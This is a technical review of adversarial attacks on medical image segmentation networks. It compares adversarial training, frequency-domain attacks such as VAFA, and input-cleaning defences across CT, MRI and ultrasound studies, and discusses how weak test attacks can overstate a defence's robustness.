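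## Does adversarial training work for other organs and imaging tasks?

The Johns Hopkins experiment covered one organ in scans from one hospital. In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza and colleagues tried adversarial training on all ten tasks of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon (MSD), a public competition with 2,633 CT and MRI volumes. The targets include whole organs such as the liver and spleen, a small brain structure called the hippocampus, and tumours of the lung and colon. Each task has between 30 and 750 patients.

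nnU-Net, which won the competition, trains several models for each task. Doing the same with adversarial training would take a great deal of computation, so Daza and colleagues designed a smaller model called ROG. It is a single network that adjusts its block size to each task. It has 2.6 million parameters, a tenth as many as U-Net++, an extension of U-Net. The network works at four resolutions and repeatedly passes features between them. Making it longer helped with large objects but harmed small ones, so they settled on a compromise.

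### How "free" adversarial training works

PGD training uses most of its computation on perturbations that it then throws away. With five steps, that is five of the six runs of backpropagation in each update. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced for photographs in 2019, uses every run both to adjust the perturbation and to update the network. One run can produce the gradient with respect to the parameters and the gradient with respect to the scan, and the program applies both at once:

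$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta - \tau\,\nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}(X + r;\Theta)$$

$$r \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\left(r + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X \mathcal{L}(X + r;\Theta))\right)$$

Here τ is the learning rate, and clip has the same function as the projection in PGD. The program then repeats this on the same batch, using the new parameters and perturbation. After m repetitions, called replays, it moves to the next batch and starts from the last perturbation.

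For example, a voxel's perturbation might start at 0, with a budget of 10.2 HU. If the first gradient is positive, the perturbation becomes +10.2 HU. If the second is also positive, clipping keeps the perturbation at +10.2. A negative third gradient returns it to 0, and a negative fourth takes it to −10.2. Each of these four runs also updates the network.

With five attack steps per update, the 10,000 updates in the Johns Hopkins schedule require about 60,000 runs of backpropagation. Free training with five replays would need 10,000 runs for the same number of updates. But those updates would cover 2,000 different batches instead of 10,000, because free training uses each batch five times in a row. The perturbations would also be less well fitted to the current batch and parameters, because the first replay uses a perturbation left over from a different batch, and each later replay uses one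 computed before the latest parameter update.

According to their code page, Daza and colleagues first trained ROG on clean images and then fine-tuned it with free adversarial training. They used five replays and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

The budget of 8/255 may be much smaller than the 3% in the Johns Hopkins study, even though the two numbers are almost equal. Daza and colleagues clip extreme intensities and then rescale the rest to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They don't specify in the main text of their paper whether 8/255 is a fraction of the intensity range or a number on this new scale. If intensities follow a bell curve, the clipped range is about five standard deviations wide, so a budget of 8/255 on the new scale would be only about 0.6% of the range.

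### AutoAttack for 3D scans

To test ROG, Daza and colleagues adapted AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published for image classifiers in 2020. Two of the four are versions of AutoPGD, which chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and shortens them when the loss stops rising. One version raises the cross-entropy. The other raises the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which for a voxel with correct class y is

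$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for class i, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The ratio is negative while the label is correct and positive once it is wrong. Dividing by the gap between scores means that an attacker gets the same value if every score is ten times as large, so a network can't weaken the attack simply by producing larger scores. The formula needs at least three classes, and the project page, *Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2021), lists this attack only for tasks with more than two.

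The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision. It treats the network as linear near the current image and moves towards the closest point where the decision should change. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to cubes of voxels and keeps those that damage the output. It uses no gradient, so the attacker only needs to see the network's scores.

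Daza and colleagues count each of the four attacks as successful on a scan if the scan's Dice score falls below half the average clean score for that task. The threshold is 0.44 for a task with an average of 0.88, and 0.23 for one with an average of 0.46. This rule treats scans unequally, because a scan that scores 0.5 without an attack needs a much smaller drop to cross the threshold than one that scores 0.9. A scan on which the network misses a tumour completely is below the threshold before any attack. For their overall measure, they take the worst result on each scan across the four attacks.

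### Results without a defence

Daza and colleagues trained on 80% of the scans and tested on the rest. The gradient-based attacks took five steps, with perturbation limits from 5/255 to 16/255, and Square Attack used 500 to 5,000 queries. The table gives average Dice scores over the ten tasks for ROG trained only on clean images.

| Attack | Mean Dice |
|---|---|
| None | 0.738 |
| AutoPGD with cross-entropy | 0.122 |
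| AutoPGD with DLR | 0.358 |
| FAB | 0.738 |
| Square Attack | 0.579 |

FAB found no successful perturbations, but this is not evidence that the network is robust. The score under FAB matches the clean score to four decimal places, which suggests that the attack returned the original scan whenever it failed to reach the threshold. Daza and colleagues suspect that FAB's linear approximation is unsuited to segmentation. This is plausible, because an attack on a classifier has to change only one decision, whereas halving the Dice score requires changing the labels of many voxels together.

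Square Attack lowered the average by 16 points without using the network's parameters. It needed far more computation than the other attacks because a 3D scan has so many possible cubes to try.

Plain PGD did much less damage than AutoPGD. Daza and colleagues measured the area under the curve of average Dice score against budget, rescaled to give an average over all budgets. It was 0.48 for PGD and 0.30 for AutoPGD with cross-entropy. Daza and colleagues think earlier studies underestimated the danger because they relied on PGD.

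With only five steps, however, step size matters a great deal. AutoPGD can reach the limit of the perturbation budget in its first step, while PGD with small steps may never reach it. If PGD's steps were small, more steps might have narrowed the gap. The Johns Hopkins attack doesn't have this problem because its steps were large enough to reach the limit.

### What free adversarial training changed

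Free adversarial training generally made ROG more robust on the MSD tasks, and on most of them it did so without a large loss of accuracy on clean scans. Daza and colleagues plot curves for each task rather than giving a table of scores, so readers can't compare this loss precisely with the nearly nine-point loss in the Johns Hopkins study.

Adversarial training improved robustness most for large structures, such as the liver, and for structures with a definite shape, such as the left atrium of the heart. This may be partly because the Dice score is less sensitive to errors in large organs, and partly because small perturbations can't erase strong edges.

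The pancreas has neither advantage, and Daza and colleagues don't mention it among the structures that gained most. They made all their design choices on the pancreas and prostate tasks, to avoid tuning ROG on the other eight. ROG's pancreas results may therefore be slightly better than if the pancreas task hadn't guided its design. On the competition's test scans, ROG and nnU-Net both scored 0.66 on the pancreas task, which also includes pancreatic tumours.

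The competition scores can't show how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because that requires comparing ROG before and after fine-tuning. ROG's mean Dice was 0.69 and nnU-Net's was 0.75, but this comparison used clean scans and two very different systems, one of them an ensemble of several models. Daza and colleagues also don't specify whether they submitted the ROG trained on clean images or the fine-tuned one. The gap varies widely between tasks. Both systems scored 0.89 on the hippocampus, while on lung tumours ROG scored 0.36 and nnU-Net 0.69, which accounts for over 40% of the total difference across the ten tasks.

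On an attacked liver scan, nnU-Net's outline broke into pieces and the tumour disappeared, while the fine-tuned ROG's outline hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that ROG had trained on such attacks and nnU-Net had not, so the example doesn't show whether ROG's design also contributed.

### nnU-Net on the heart and hippocampus

nnU-Net can itself undergo adversarial training. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) includes tests of nnU-Net on MSD heart, hippocampus and prostate scans, using PGD attacks with 100 steps. *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs* (2022) compares versions of nnU-Net that differ in a setting called Δε, which controls how the training adjusts its perturbation budget. These are some of the results on validation scans, with the strongest attack in the comparison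 for each structure:

| Structure | Δε | Clean Dice | Attacked Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1 | 0.890 | 0.693 |
| Heart | 5 | 0.910 | 0.768 |
| Heart | 9 | 0.904 | 0.768 |
| Hippocampus | 0.1 | 0.786 | 0.500 |
| Hippocampus | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.559 |
| Hippocampus | 0.9 | 0.767 | 0.564 |

On the heart, raising Δε from 1 to 5 improved scores both under attack and on clean scans. On the hippocampus, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the score under attack by six points but lowered the clean score by two. Greater robustness therefore doesn't always reduce clean accuracy, even with the same kind of network and training method.

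All of these networks had adversarial training, so the table doesn't show the full loss of accuracy it causes. For a rough comparison, nnU-Net's competition entry, which had no adversarial training, scored 0.93 on the heart and 0.89 on the hippocampus. The best defended versions scored about two points lower on the heart and ten points lower on the hippocampus. But the competition entry combined several models and was tested on different scans, so some of the gap isn't due to the defence. The attacks also limit the total size of the change rather than the change at each voxel, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for ROG or the Johns Hopkins network.

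### A model that judges CT image quality

In a more recent experiment, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) reported no measurable loss. Their paper, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, is about a network that helps hospitals choose a radiation dose. A lower dose is safer for the patient but makes the image noisier. To find out how low the dose can go, physicists scan a phantom, a plastic object with known contents, and ask people whether they can still see small, faint inserts in the image. The network is a model observer, a program that predicts their answers.

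The phantom held cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide, and the scanner used eight dose settings. Human observers rated from 0 to 3 how sure they were that each image contained a cylinder, and pointed to the cylinder's centre. Balli and colleagues used 30,000 of these images. Their U-Net predicts the rating with its encoder and the position with its decoder.

Without a defence, FGSM changed the predicted rating on up to 75% of images with perturbations too faint to see. Attacks on the position succeeded on up to about 42% at moderate budgets. Balli and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer by minimising

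$$\|\eta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x + \eta)$$

where x is the image, η is the perturbation, and g falls as the wrong answer overtakes the right one. The constant c sets how much the attack values success over a small perturbation. This attack succeeded on 52% of images for the rating and 55% for the position.

For the defence, Balli and colleagues gave clean and perturbed images equal weight in the loss:

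$$\bar{\mathcal{L}} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}(x) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}(x_{adv})$$

They computed new perturbed images during training. In a preliminary experiment, they had instead attacked a trained network, retrained it on the results and repeated this several times, but the network became no more robust. This supports the reasoning behind the min-max formula on CT images, though only for a phantom.

After training against attacks on the rating, the network resisted nearly all FGSM perturbations with a budget of up to 0.01. At a budget of about 0.1, the attack still succeeded on roughly 60% of images. The Carlini–Wagner attack's success on the rating fell from 52% to 7%. Attacks on position also became less effective, although the training hadn't included them, which makes sense because the decoder uses the encoder's features. When Balli and colleagues added attacks on position to the training, FGSM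 succeeded less often on that task. They report a Carlini–Wagner success rate of 12.5% for this second network, but apparently for attacks on the rating, so it may not be comparable with the original 55% for position.

The original and defended networks showed no statistically significant difference in ordinary performance, measured as the area under a curve that counts a detection only when the network also finds the right location. Both performed close to the human observers.

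The fall to 7% is less impressive because the Carlini–Wagner attack was already weak against the undefended network. An attack with no fixed budget should mislead an undefended network on almost every image, and Balli and colleagues note that such attacks can do so elsewhere. Here it did worse than FGSM's best result. The network gives its rating as a single number, which Balli and colleagues converted into four classes for the attack. This may have given the attack a poor gradient to follow. They didn't test iterative attacks with a fixed budget, such as PGD.

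### X-rays of rotated patients

The phrase "adversarial training" also appears in work that involves no attack. In *Adversarial robustness improvement for X-ray bone segmentation using synthetic data* (Fok, Fieselmann and colleagues, 2024), the "adversarial" images are chest X-rays of patients turned slightly to one side. Such images are rare in training data, and segmentation models outline the collarbones less accurately on them.

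Fok and colleagues made synthetic X-rays from 116 CT scans by calculating how much radiation would pass through each patient from 21 angles between −20° and 20°. They marked the collarbones in the CT scans with an existing program, TotalSegmentator, and projected these outlines in the same way. They trained three U-Nets. The first used only real X-rays, the second also used 288 synthetic images of well-positioned patients, and the third used 2,016 synthetic images covering all the angles. The table gives Dice scores on synthetic images of 20 other patients and on 350 real X-rays.

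| Training images | −20° to −12° | −2° to 2° | 12° to 20° | Real X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 79.1 | 83.8 | 76.7 | 92.6 |
| Real and well-positioned synthetic | 87.1 | 89.6 | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Real and synthetic at all angles | 88.5 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 92.3 |

Most of the improvement came from adding synthetic images of any kind. For rotations of 12° to 20°, the score rose by 9.3 points with well-positioned synthetic images and by another 2.9 with rotated ones. For the opposite rotation, the gains were 8.0 and 1.4 points. The networks may simply have learned what synthetic X-rays look like, or how TotalSegmentator outlines collarbones, since it also produced the test outlines.

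Performance on real X-rays fell by only 0.3 points, but this doesn't show how much adversarial training would reduce it. The method is data augmentation, in which developers add altered or synthetic images to the training set. Nobody calculated a perturbation to make the network fail, and the training images stayed the same as the network learned. The results show that a U-Net can learn to handle rotation, but they don't show that it can resist an attacker.

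### Why does the cost vary so much?

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training makes networks perform worse on clean images. Dong and colleagues write that it generally doesn't, whereas Lu and colleagues write that it often does. The studies that attack both standard and defended networks don't resolve this, partly because they measure different things.

| Study and task | Clean performance, before → after | Performance under attack, before → after |
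|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, pancreas in CT | Dice 87.8% → 79.1% | Dice 2.0% → 66.0% (I-FGSM) |
| *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, ten CT and MRI tasks | Dice 73.8% → little lower in most tasks | Dice 12.2% (AutoPGD) → generally higher |
| Balli and colleagues, rating of CT phantom images | No significant difference | Attack success 52% → 7% (Carlini–Wagner) |

The size of the training budget could explain some of the variation, because a network trained against smaller changes can keep using fainter edges. The reported budgets for ROG and the Johns Hopkins network are nearly equal, but if ROG's applies to the rescaled intensities, its training was much milder, so its loss should be smaller.

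The target matters too. The heart and hippocampus results suggest that a large structure with a clear outline loses less than a small one, and ROG's results suggest the same for robustness. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the cylinders in the phantom were only a few millimetres wide. Texture may also matter. Balli and colleagues compared 93 measures of brightness and texture in original and attacked images, and found that successful attacks changed mainly local texture. One texture measure rose by about 35% in successful FGSM attacks on the rating. The undefended network apparently relied on texture. In a phantom made of uniform plastic, fine texture is mostly scanner noise, so a network loses little by ignoring it. In an abdominal scan, however, texture can help to distinguish the pancreas from the bowel next to it.

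The studies also differ in how much the networks learned from clean images. The Johns Hopkins network trained only on perturbed blocks. ROG had already learned its tasks from clean scans before fine-tuning, and Balli and colleagues gave clean images half the weight throughout. Both approaches directly reward accuracy on clean scans, and both studies reported little or no loss of that accuracy. Mixing in clean images may not be enough, though. Lu and colleagues, who describe adversarial training as a mixture of clean and attacked images, say it often lowers clean accuracy.

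Training on a mixture of clean and adversarial blocks from the Johns Hopkins scans would be fairly simple. If half the blocks in each update were clean and the attack budget stayed at 10.2 HU, any recovery in clean Dice would show how much of the loss came from leaving out clean images. The score under attack would show how much robustness was lost.

There is little newer evidence on 3D segmentation networks. The closest work since ROG is the frequency-domain training published in 2023, which uses a different kind of attack. More recent studies have looked for ways to improve robustness without lowering accuracy on clean images. Lu and colleagues report that their noise-based defence does this. On CT images of lung nodules, combining it with adversarial training made the network more robust than adversarial training alone did. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule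 Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) left the network unchanged and processed the attacked images instead, which gave only partial protection.

A smaller drop in performance on clean scans may also mean that the training attack was weaker. The Johns Hopkins network was trained against a new five-step attack at every update. ROG's perturbations changed by one step per update, and Balli and colleagues appear to have used a single-step attack. Weaker perturbations let a network keep more of the features that help on clean scans, including some that a stronger attack could exploit. ROG's small drop on clean scans is therefore an advantage only if its robustness holds against attacks with many more steps than the five used in the main tests.

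## Does a model trained against one attack withstand others?

A network trained against one kind of change to a scan can remain vulnerable to others. In *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, Hanif, Naseer and colleagues trained a network against PGD on abdominal CT. Its mean Dice score was 65.5% under PGD but only 42.5% under VAFA, a frequency-domain attack.

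### How VAFA changes a scan

VAFA compresses the scan, much as JPEG compresses a photograph, and chooses what to discard so that the segmentation fails. It first cuts the scan into cubic blocks, 32 voxels wide in the main experiments. A discrete cosine transform (DCT) then gives one coefficient for the strength of each wave in the block, from broad changes in brightness to fine grain. Each block also has a table that holds one number, q, for every coefficient c. The attack divides the coefficient by q, rounds the result to a whole number, and multiplies by q again:

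$$c' = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

It then reverses the transform and joins the blocks back together.

Suppose a block has coefficients of 47 and 9. If q is 1 for both, neither changes. If q is 20 for both, 47 becomes 2.35, rounds to 2 and returns as 40, while 9 becomes 0.45 and rounds to 0, which removes that wave from the block. If q is 18 for the first coefficient, 47 becomes 2.61, rounds to 3 and returns as 54. By choosing q, the attack can weaken, strengthen or remove a wave, but it can't change a coefficient by more than half of q.

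Every table starts filled with ones. At each step, the attack runs the network on the altered scan and calculates how each q affects the Dice loss and the structural similarity between the altered and original scans. It then moves each q up or down by 1 to raise the loss while keeping the similarity high. Each q stays between 1 and a limit, which was 20 in the CT training experiments. The attack uses a smooth approximation of rounding because exact rounding would hide much of the effect of q, since a rounded number usually stays the same when its input shifts slightly.

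VAFA is much more effective with larger blocks. Hanif and colleagues attacked the transformer-based network UNETR, which scored 74.3% on clean scans. VAFA lowered its score to 56.2% with blocks 8 voxels wide and to 32.4% with blocks 32 voxels wide. A version that treated each slice separately, in squares 8 pixels wide, lowered it only to 61.7%, about as much as PGD did. Larger blocks contain longer, lower-frequency waves. The longest repeats every 16 voxels in an 8-voxel block and every 64 in a 32-voxel block. Malik and colleagues traced nearly all of VAFA's effect to the lowest frequencies, which may be why larger blocks work so much better.

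### Training against PGD and training against VAFA

The CT data were the BTCV scans, here under the name Synapse, with 18 for training and 12 for testing. PGD took 20 steps and could change each voxel by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, half the budget that Malik and colleagues used. These are the mean Dice scores for UNETR, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
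| Standard | 74.3 | 62.8 | 62.7 | 32.2 |
| With Gaussian noise | 73.2 | 61.8 | 61.4 | 30.0 |
| Against PGD | 73.5 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 42.5 |
| Against VAFA | 74.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 66.3 |

The PGD-trained network lost 8 points under PGD and 31 under VAFA. The VAFA-trained network lost about 10 under PGD and 8 under VAFA. Hanif and colleagues conclude that training against VAFA protects against both kinds of attack, whereas training against attacks on voxels leaves a network vulnerable to VAFA.

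The UNETR results complicate this conclusion, because the PGD attack was too mild to do much damage even to the undefended network. PGD training raised the score under PGD by only about 3 points, and VAFA training raised it by about 2, to 64.8%. Under VAFA, PGD training raised the score by 10 points, but VAFA training raised it by 34.

The results for UNETR++, a more recent network, are less favourable to either method:

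| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 45.3 |
| Against PGD | 75.4 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 38.2 |
| Against VAFA, with consistency loss | 82.7 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 78.2 |

PGD training made this network worse on every kind of scan, including those attacked with PGD. VAFA training protected it very well against VAFA but lowered its scores under FGSM and PGD by 6 to 7 points. Training can therefore make a network more robust to one attack and less robust to another. Some of the losses may also come from how the training was done. Hanif and colleagues used undefended networks already trained by their developers but did the adversarial training themselves, and a shorter or less suitable schedule could have lowered all the scores of the defended versions.

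All of these averages include the background, which is easy to label and raises the scores. If the average covers 13 organs plus the background, and the background scores 99%, a mean of 42.5% corresponds to 38.2% for the organs alone, and a mean of 73.5% to 71.5%. Excluding the background hardly changes the comparison between the defences, but the reported averages can't be read as typical organ scores. The paper gives no separate result for the pancreas.

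### Is VAFA simply a larger attack?

PGD and VAFA have different kinds of budget, so the PGD-trained network may have failed because VAFA changed the scan more. The network had trained on changes of at most 4 per voxel on a scale of 0 to 255. With q limited to 20, VAFA changes no DCT coefficient by more than 10. A standard DCT preserves the sum of squares, so the root-mean-square change across the voxels can't exceed 10 either, assuming that VAFA uses the same scale. The typical change is probably well below 10, but VAFA sets no separate limit for individual voxels.

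Hanif and colleagues also measured how similar the attacked scans looked to the originals, using a perceptual score on which 100 means identical. On UNETR, scans attacked with VAFA scored 97.5, while those attacked with PGD scored 98.9 at a budget of 4 and 95.3 at a budget of 8. PGD at the larger budget therefore altered the scans more than VAFA did, but it lowered Dice only to 50.8%, compared with 32.2% for VAFA. So the size of the change, as this score measures it, doesn't account for all of VAFA's advantage over PGD on an undefended network.

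To help settle the question, researchers could attack the PGD-trained network with a version of VAFA that returns every voxel to within 4 of its original value after each step. If the network still lost 20 or 30 points, PGD must have missed harmful changes within its budget during training. If it lost only 8, the original VAFA succeeded by exceeding that budget, and the training worked as intended.

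### The frequency consistency loss

VAFA training combines the Dice loss on the clean scan with the Dice loss on the attacked scan. Hanif and colleagues also added a third term, the frequency consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different outputs on the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{fr} = \left\| \mathrm{DCT}(f(X)) - \mathrm{DCT}(f(X')) \right\|_1$$

Here f(X) and f(X′) are the network's class scores for every voxel of the clean and attacked scans, and the bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. A difference at a single voxel spreads over many waves, so this sum penalises it more than a smooth difference with the same sum of squares.

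The next table gives the change in Dice, in percentage points, from adding this term to VAFA training. The heart scans come from the ACDC dataset, for which Hanif and colleagues halved the limits on both attacks.

| Scans and network | Clean | I-FGSM | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, UNETR | +1.0 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Abdominal CT, UNETR++ | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Heart MRI, UNETR | +1.5 | −0.1 | +3.3 |
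| Heart MRI, UNETR++ | +2.4 | +7.3 | +2.8 |

The clean score rose in all four cases, which is some evidence that the term reduces how much adversarial training lowers that score. On CT, however, the gains are between zero and two points on 12 test scans, and the study did not repeat training runs to show how much scores vary by chance. It also did not compare the term with the same penalty applied directly to the class scores, so the DCT may not be necessary.

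### How a defence can look stronger than it is

Testing a defence with a weak or short attack is the simplest way to overestimate it. With blocks 8 voxels wide, VAFA lowered the undefended UNETR's score to 61.3% after 10 steps, 56.2% after 20 and 52.3% after 60. Yet Hanif and colleagues tested their VAFA-trained networks with only 20 steps, using the same block size and limit on q as in training. Blocks 48 voxels wide damaged the undefended network more than blocks of 32 did, and might well do the same to the defended one. The defended network's score of 66.3% is for the attack used in training, and it could be considerably lower for a longer attack or one with larger blocks.

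A defence can also make an attacker's gradient misleading without removing the weakness. Suppose a developer rounds every CT value to the nearest 20 HU before segmentation. A voxel at 49 HU becomes 40, and raising it by a hundredth of a unit makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the voxel unchanged. But raising it by a permitted 10.2 HU gives 59.2, which rounds to 60. The rounding has increased the change to 20 HU, and the network may be more vulnerable than before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, or replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, as VAFA does with its own.

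Misleading gradients often show up in the results. Twenty-step PGD should do at least as much damage as one-step FGSM with the same budget, but on the undefended UNETR++, FGSM lowered Dice to 73.1% and PGD only to 77.5%. PGD clearly missed stronger perturbations within its budget, so its scores overestimate this network's robustness. The cause could be the gradient, the step size or the choice of loss. Another check is to raise the budget. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023), which studied photographs, found that accuracy eventually fell to zero at larger budgets and took this as a sign that its gradients were valid. An attacker who can change the image almost without limit could simply erase the organ, so if a network keeps a high score against such an attacker, the attack has failed for some reason other than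 robustness.

### How researchers test segmentation of photographs

Croce and colleagues built a stronger test for segmentation, called SEA, from three attacks that use different losses. The first uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Its gradient shrinks to zero once the model is confidently wrong about a pixel, which has much the same effect as CosPGD's weights. The second uses cross-entropy but leaves out every pixel that is already wrong. The third also does this, but divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class so that small objects count as much as large ones, which could matter a great deal for the pancreas.

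Each attack runs for 300 steps, with 90 at twice the final budget, 90 at one and a half times, and 120 at the budget itself. For a budget of 10.2 HU, the limits would be 20.4, 15.3 and 10.2 HU. Starting with a larger budget helps the attack avoid getting stuck, and it usually worked better than 300 steps at the final budget or three separate runs of 100. For pixel accuracy, the test keeps the worst of the three results for each image.

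SEA can reduce accuracy much more than earlier attacks. One adversarially trained network labelled 56.6% of pixels correctly under CosPGD with a budget of 12/255, and 28.1% under SEA. CosPGD had as many steps as each attack in SEA, so a large number of steps alone doesn't make a test reliable.

Croce and colleagues also found that a training attack can be too weak to have any effect. They trained a network from an ordinary starting point against two-step PGD, and it scored 93.4% on clean photographs, the same as an undefended network. Under SEA, with the same budget of 4/255 as in training, it scored 2.6%. Without a proper test attack, it would have seemed robust with no loss of accuracy on clean photographs. With five steps in training, the network scored 91.9% on clean photographs and 86.7% under attack. Two steps were enough when training began from a network that was already robust at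 classifying photographs, and the resulting network also scored 86.7% under attack.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) tested 22 adversarially trained networks with ten attacks, including SEA's, and kept the result of the most successful attack on each image. Accuracy fell to nearly zero for every network trained on half clean and half attacked images. On street scenes, one such network labelled 92.6% of pixels correctly without an attack and 0.01% with one. When Halmosi and colleagues trained the same design on attacked images alone, it labelled 84.7% correctly without an attack and 48.4% with one.

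Medical studies report little loss of clean accuracy with VAFA training and the defence of Balli and colleagues, both of which give clean and attacked images equal weight. Results from networks for photographs show that training on a mixture of clean and attacked images can preserve clean accuracy at the expense of robustness, though not that it always does. Neither medical defence has been tested against a comparable set of attacks. Training on attacked images alone, as Li and colleagues did for the pancreas, reduces clean accuracy more, but on this evidence it is the safer choice.

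The results also show why testing a model against one attack is not enough. One network had a clean score of 49.6%, measured as intersection over union and averaged image by image. DAG, the attack that Paschali and colleagues used on brain MRI, lowered the score only to 45.3% when it took small steps, so a researcher who tested with DAG alone could have reported an almost perfect defence. The ten attacks together lowered the score to 0.02%.

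Under attack, some networks could miss a small object, such as a small bird, entirely while still segmenting most of a large one. Pixel accuracy barely reflects such a loss, and background makes up 74% of the pixels in one of the two photograph collections. In one of the most robust networks, accuracy on the foreground fell from 86.4% to 53.0%, while intersection over union, averaged over images with the background excluded, fell from 42.3% to 7.3%. In an abdominal scan, a network could similarly segment most of the liver but miss the pancreas, and an average over all organs might not reveal the failure.

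A sound test of a CT network would therefore use several losses, hundreds of steps and more than one perturbation budget, and keep the worst result for each scan. It would report each organ separately and leave out the background. It would also include attacks that don't need a gradient. SEA has none, because Croce and colleagues left the design of an efficient one to future work, but *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* includes one in its version of AutoAttack for volumes. The test would change both voxels and frequencies, since the two kinds of attack can expose different weaknesses.

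The computation required is a likely reason why medical studies fall short of this. SEA needs 900 gradient calculations for each image, 180 times as many as the five-step attack on the Johns Hopkins pancreas network, and a CT scan may contain hundreds or thousands of overlapping blocks. Developers would still learn more from running the full test on a few dozen scans than from running a five-step attack on hundreds.

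### Cleaning the image before segmentation

Some defences try to remove the perturbation by processing the image, without changing the network. Dietrich and McShannon tested three of these on ultrasound images of thyroid nodules. They trained a U-Net on images of 140 nodules, then attacked one image of each of 31 other nodules.

The attacker in this study sees only the network's predicted outline and may submit 500 altered images. One attack amplifies speckle, the grainy pattern natural to ultrasound, and concentrates it near the edge of the predicted outline. The other shifts the phase of medium-frequency waves in the image, which moves them sideways without removing them. For each attack, the attacker tries random settings and keeps the most damaging result. The attacker measures damage by comparing the output with the expert's outline, which a real attacker would seldom have, so Dietrich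 and McShannon call the experiment a stress test rather than a simulation of a real attack.

One defence blurs the image slightly and applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. A second averages the network's predictions for five randomly rescaled and blurred copies. The third also uses five altered copies, but adds noise, shifts and brightness changes, and gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority. The table gives mean Dice scores.

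| Defence | Clean | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Blur and median filter | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Random rescaling and blur | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Weighted vote of altered copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

All three defences helped against the speckle attack. The simplest did best, but it recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy. None produced a statistically significant improvement against the frequency attack. In a preprint, Dietrich and McShannon wrote that the defences did not mitigate this attack, but in the journal version they called the result inconclusive, which is the better reading. The attack had lowered Dice by 0.11. For the blur and median filter, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −0.03 to +0.05, so the filter could have lowered Dice slightly further or recovered nearly half of the loss.

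The filter did raise recall, the share of true nodule pixels that the network marks, from 0.68 to 0.75 under the frequency attack. But it also raised recall on clean images, from 0.76 to 0.81, and lowered precision, the share of marked pixels that are correct, by about 0.05 on both attacked and clean images. The filter seems to make the network draw larger outlines with or without an attack, so the higher recall is weak evidence that it removed the perturbation.

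Blurring would plausibly do little here because it mainly removes high-frequency waves. On these 256-pixel-wide images, it removes about 96% of a wave with 102 cycles across the image, but only 35% of one with 38 cycles and 1% of one with 5. The frequency attack works within this range. Blurring also can't return a shifted wave to its original position.

Even the success against speckle may not hold against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Dietrich and McShannon made the attacked images once, using the undefended network, and then applied each defence to them. An adaptive attack would be easy to run, because the attacker needs only the returned outlines and could submit the 500 images to the defended system instead. The search would then favour perturbations that survive the filter. For the two defences that use random copies, the attacker could submit each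 candidate several times and average the results. Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge that adaptive attacks might be more effective.

In *Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging* (2020), Park, Bayat and colleagues defended networks that segment brain MRI with two additional networks. The detector learns to reproduce the frequency pattern of clean images and rejects any image whose pattern it reproduces badly. The reformer then redraws the remaining images to look more like clean ones before segmentation. The best detector separated clean from attacked images with an average area under the curve of 98%, where guessing would score 50%. Its threshold allowed it to reject up to 5% of clean images.

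Park and colleagues tested this system only with DAG, and calculated the perturbations on the segmentation networks without the detector or the reformer. An attacker who knew about both could include them in the calculation:

$$\max_{r}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(R(X+r))\big) - \lambda\, E(X+r)$$

Here R is the reformer, f is the segmentation network, E is the detector's reproduction error and λ is the weight the attacker gives to passing the detector. Gradients can pass through every part, so PGD would need no other change. Whether it would succeed on brain MRI is unknown, but Croce and colleagues point out that similar defences for image classifiers have failed under stronger tests.

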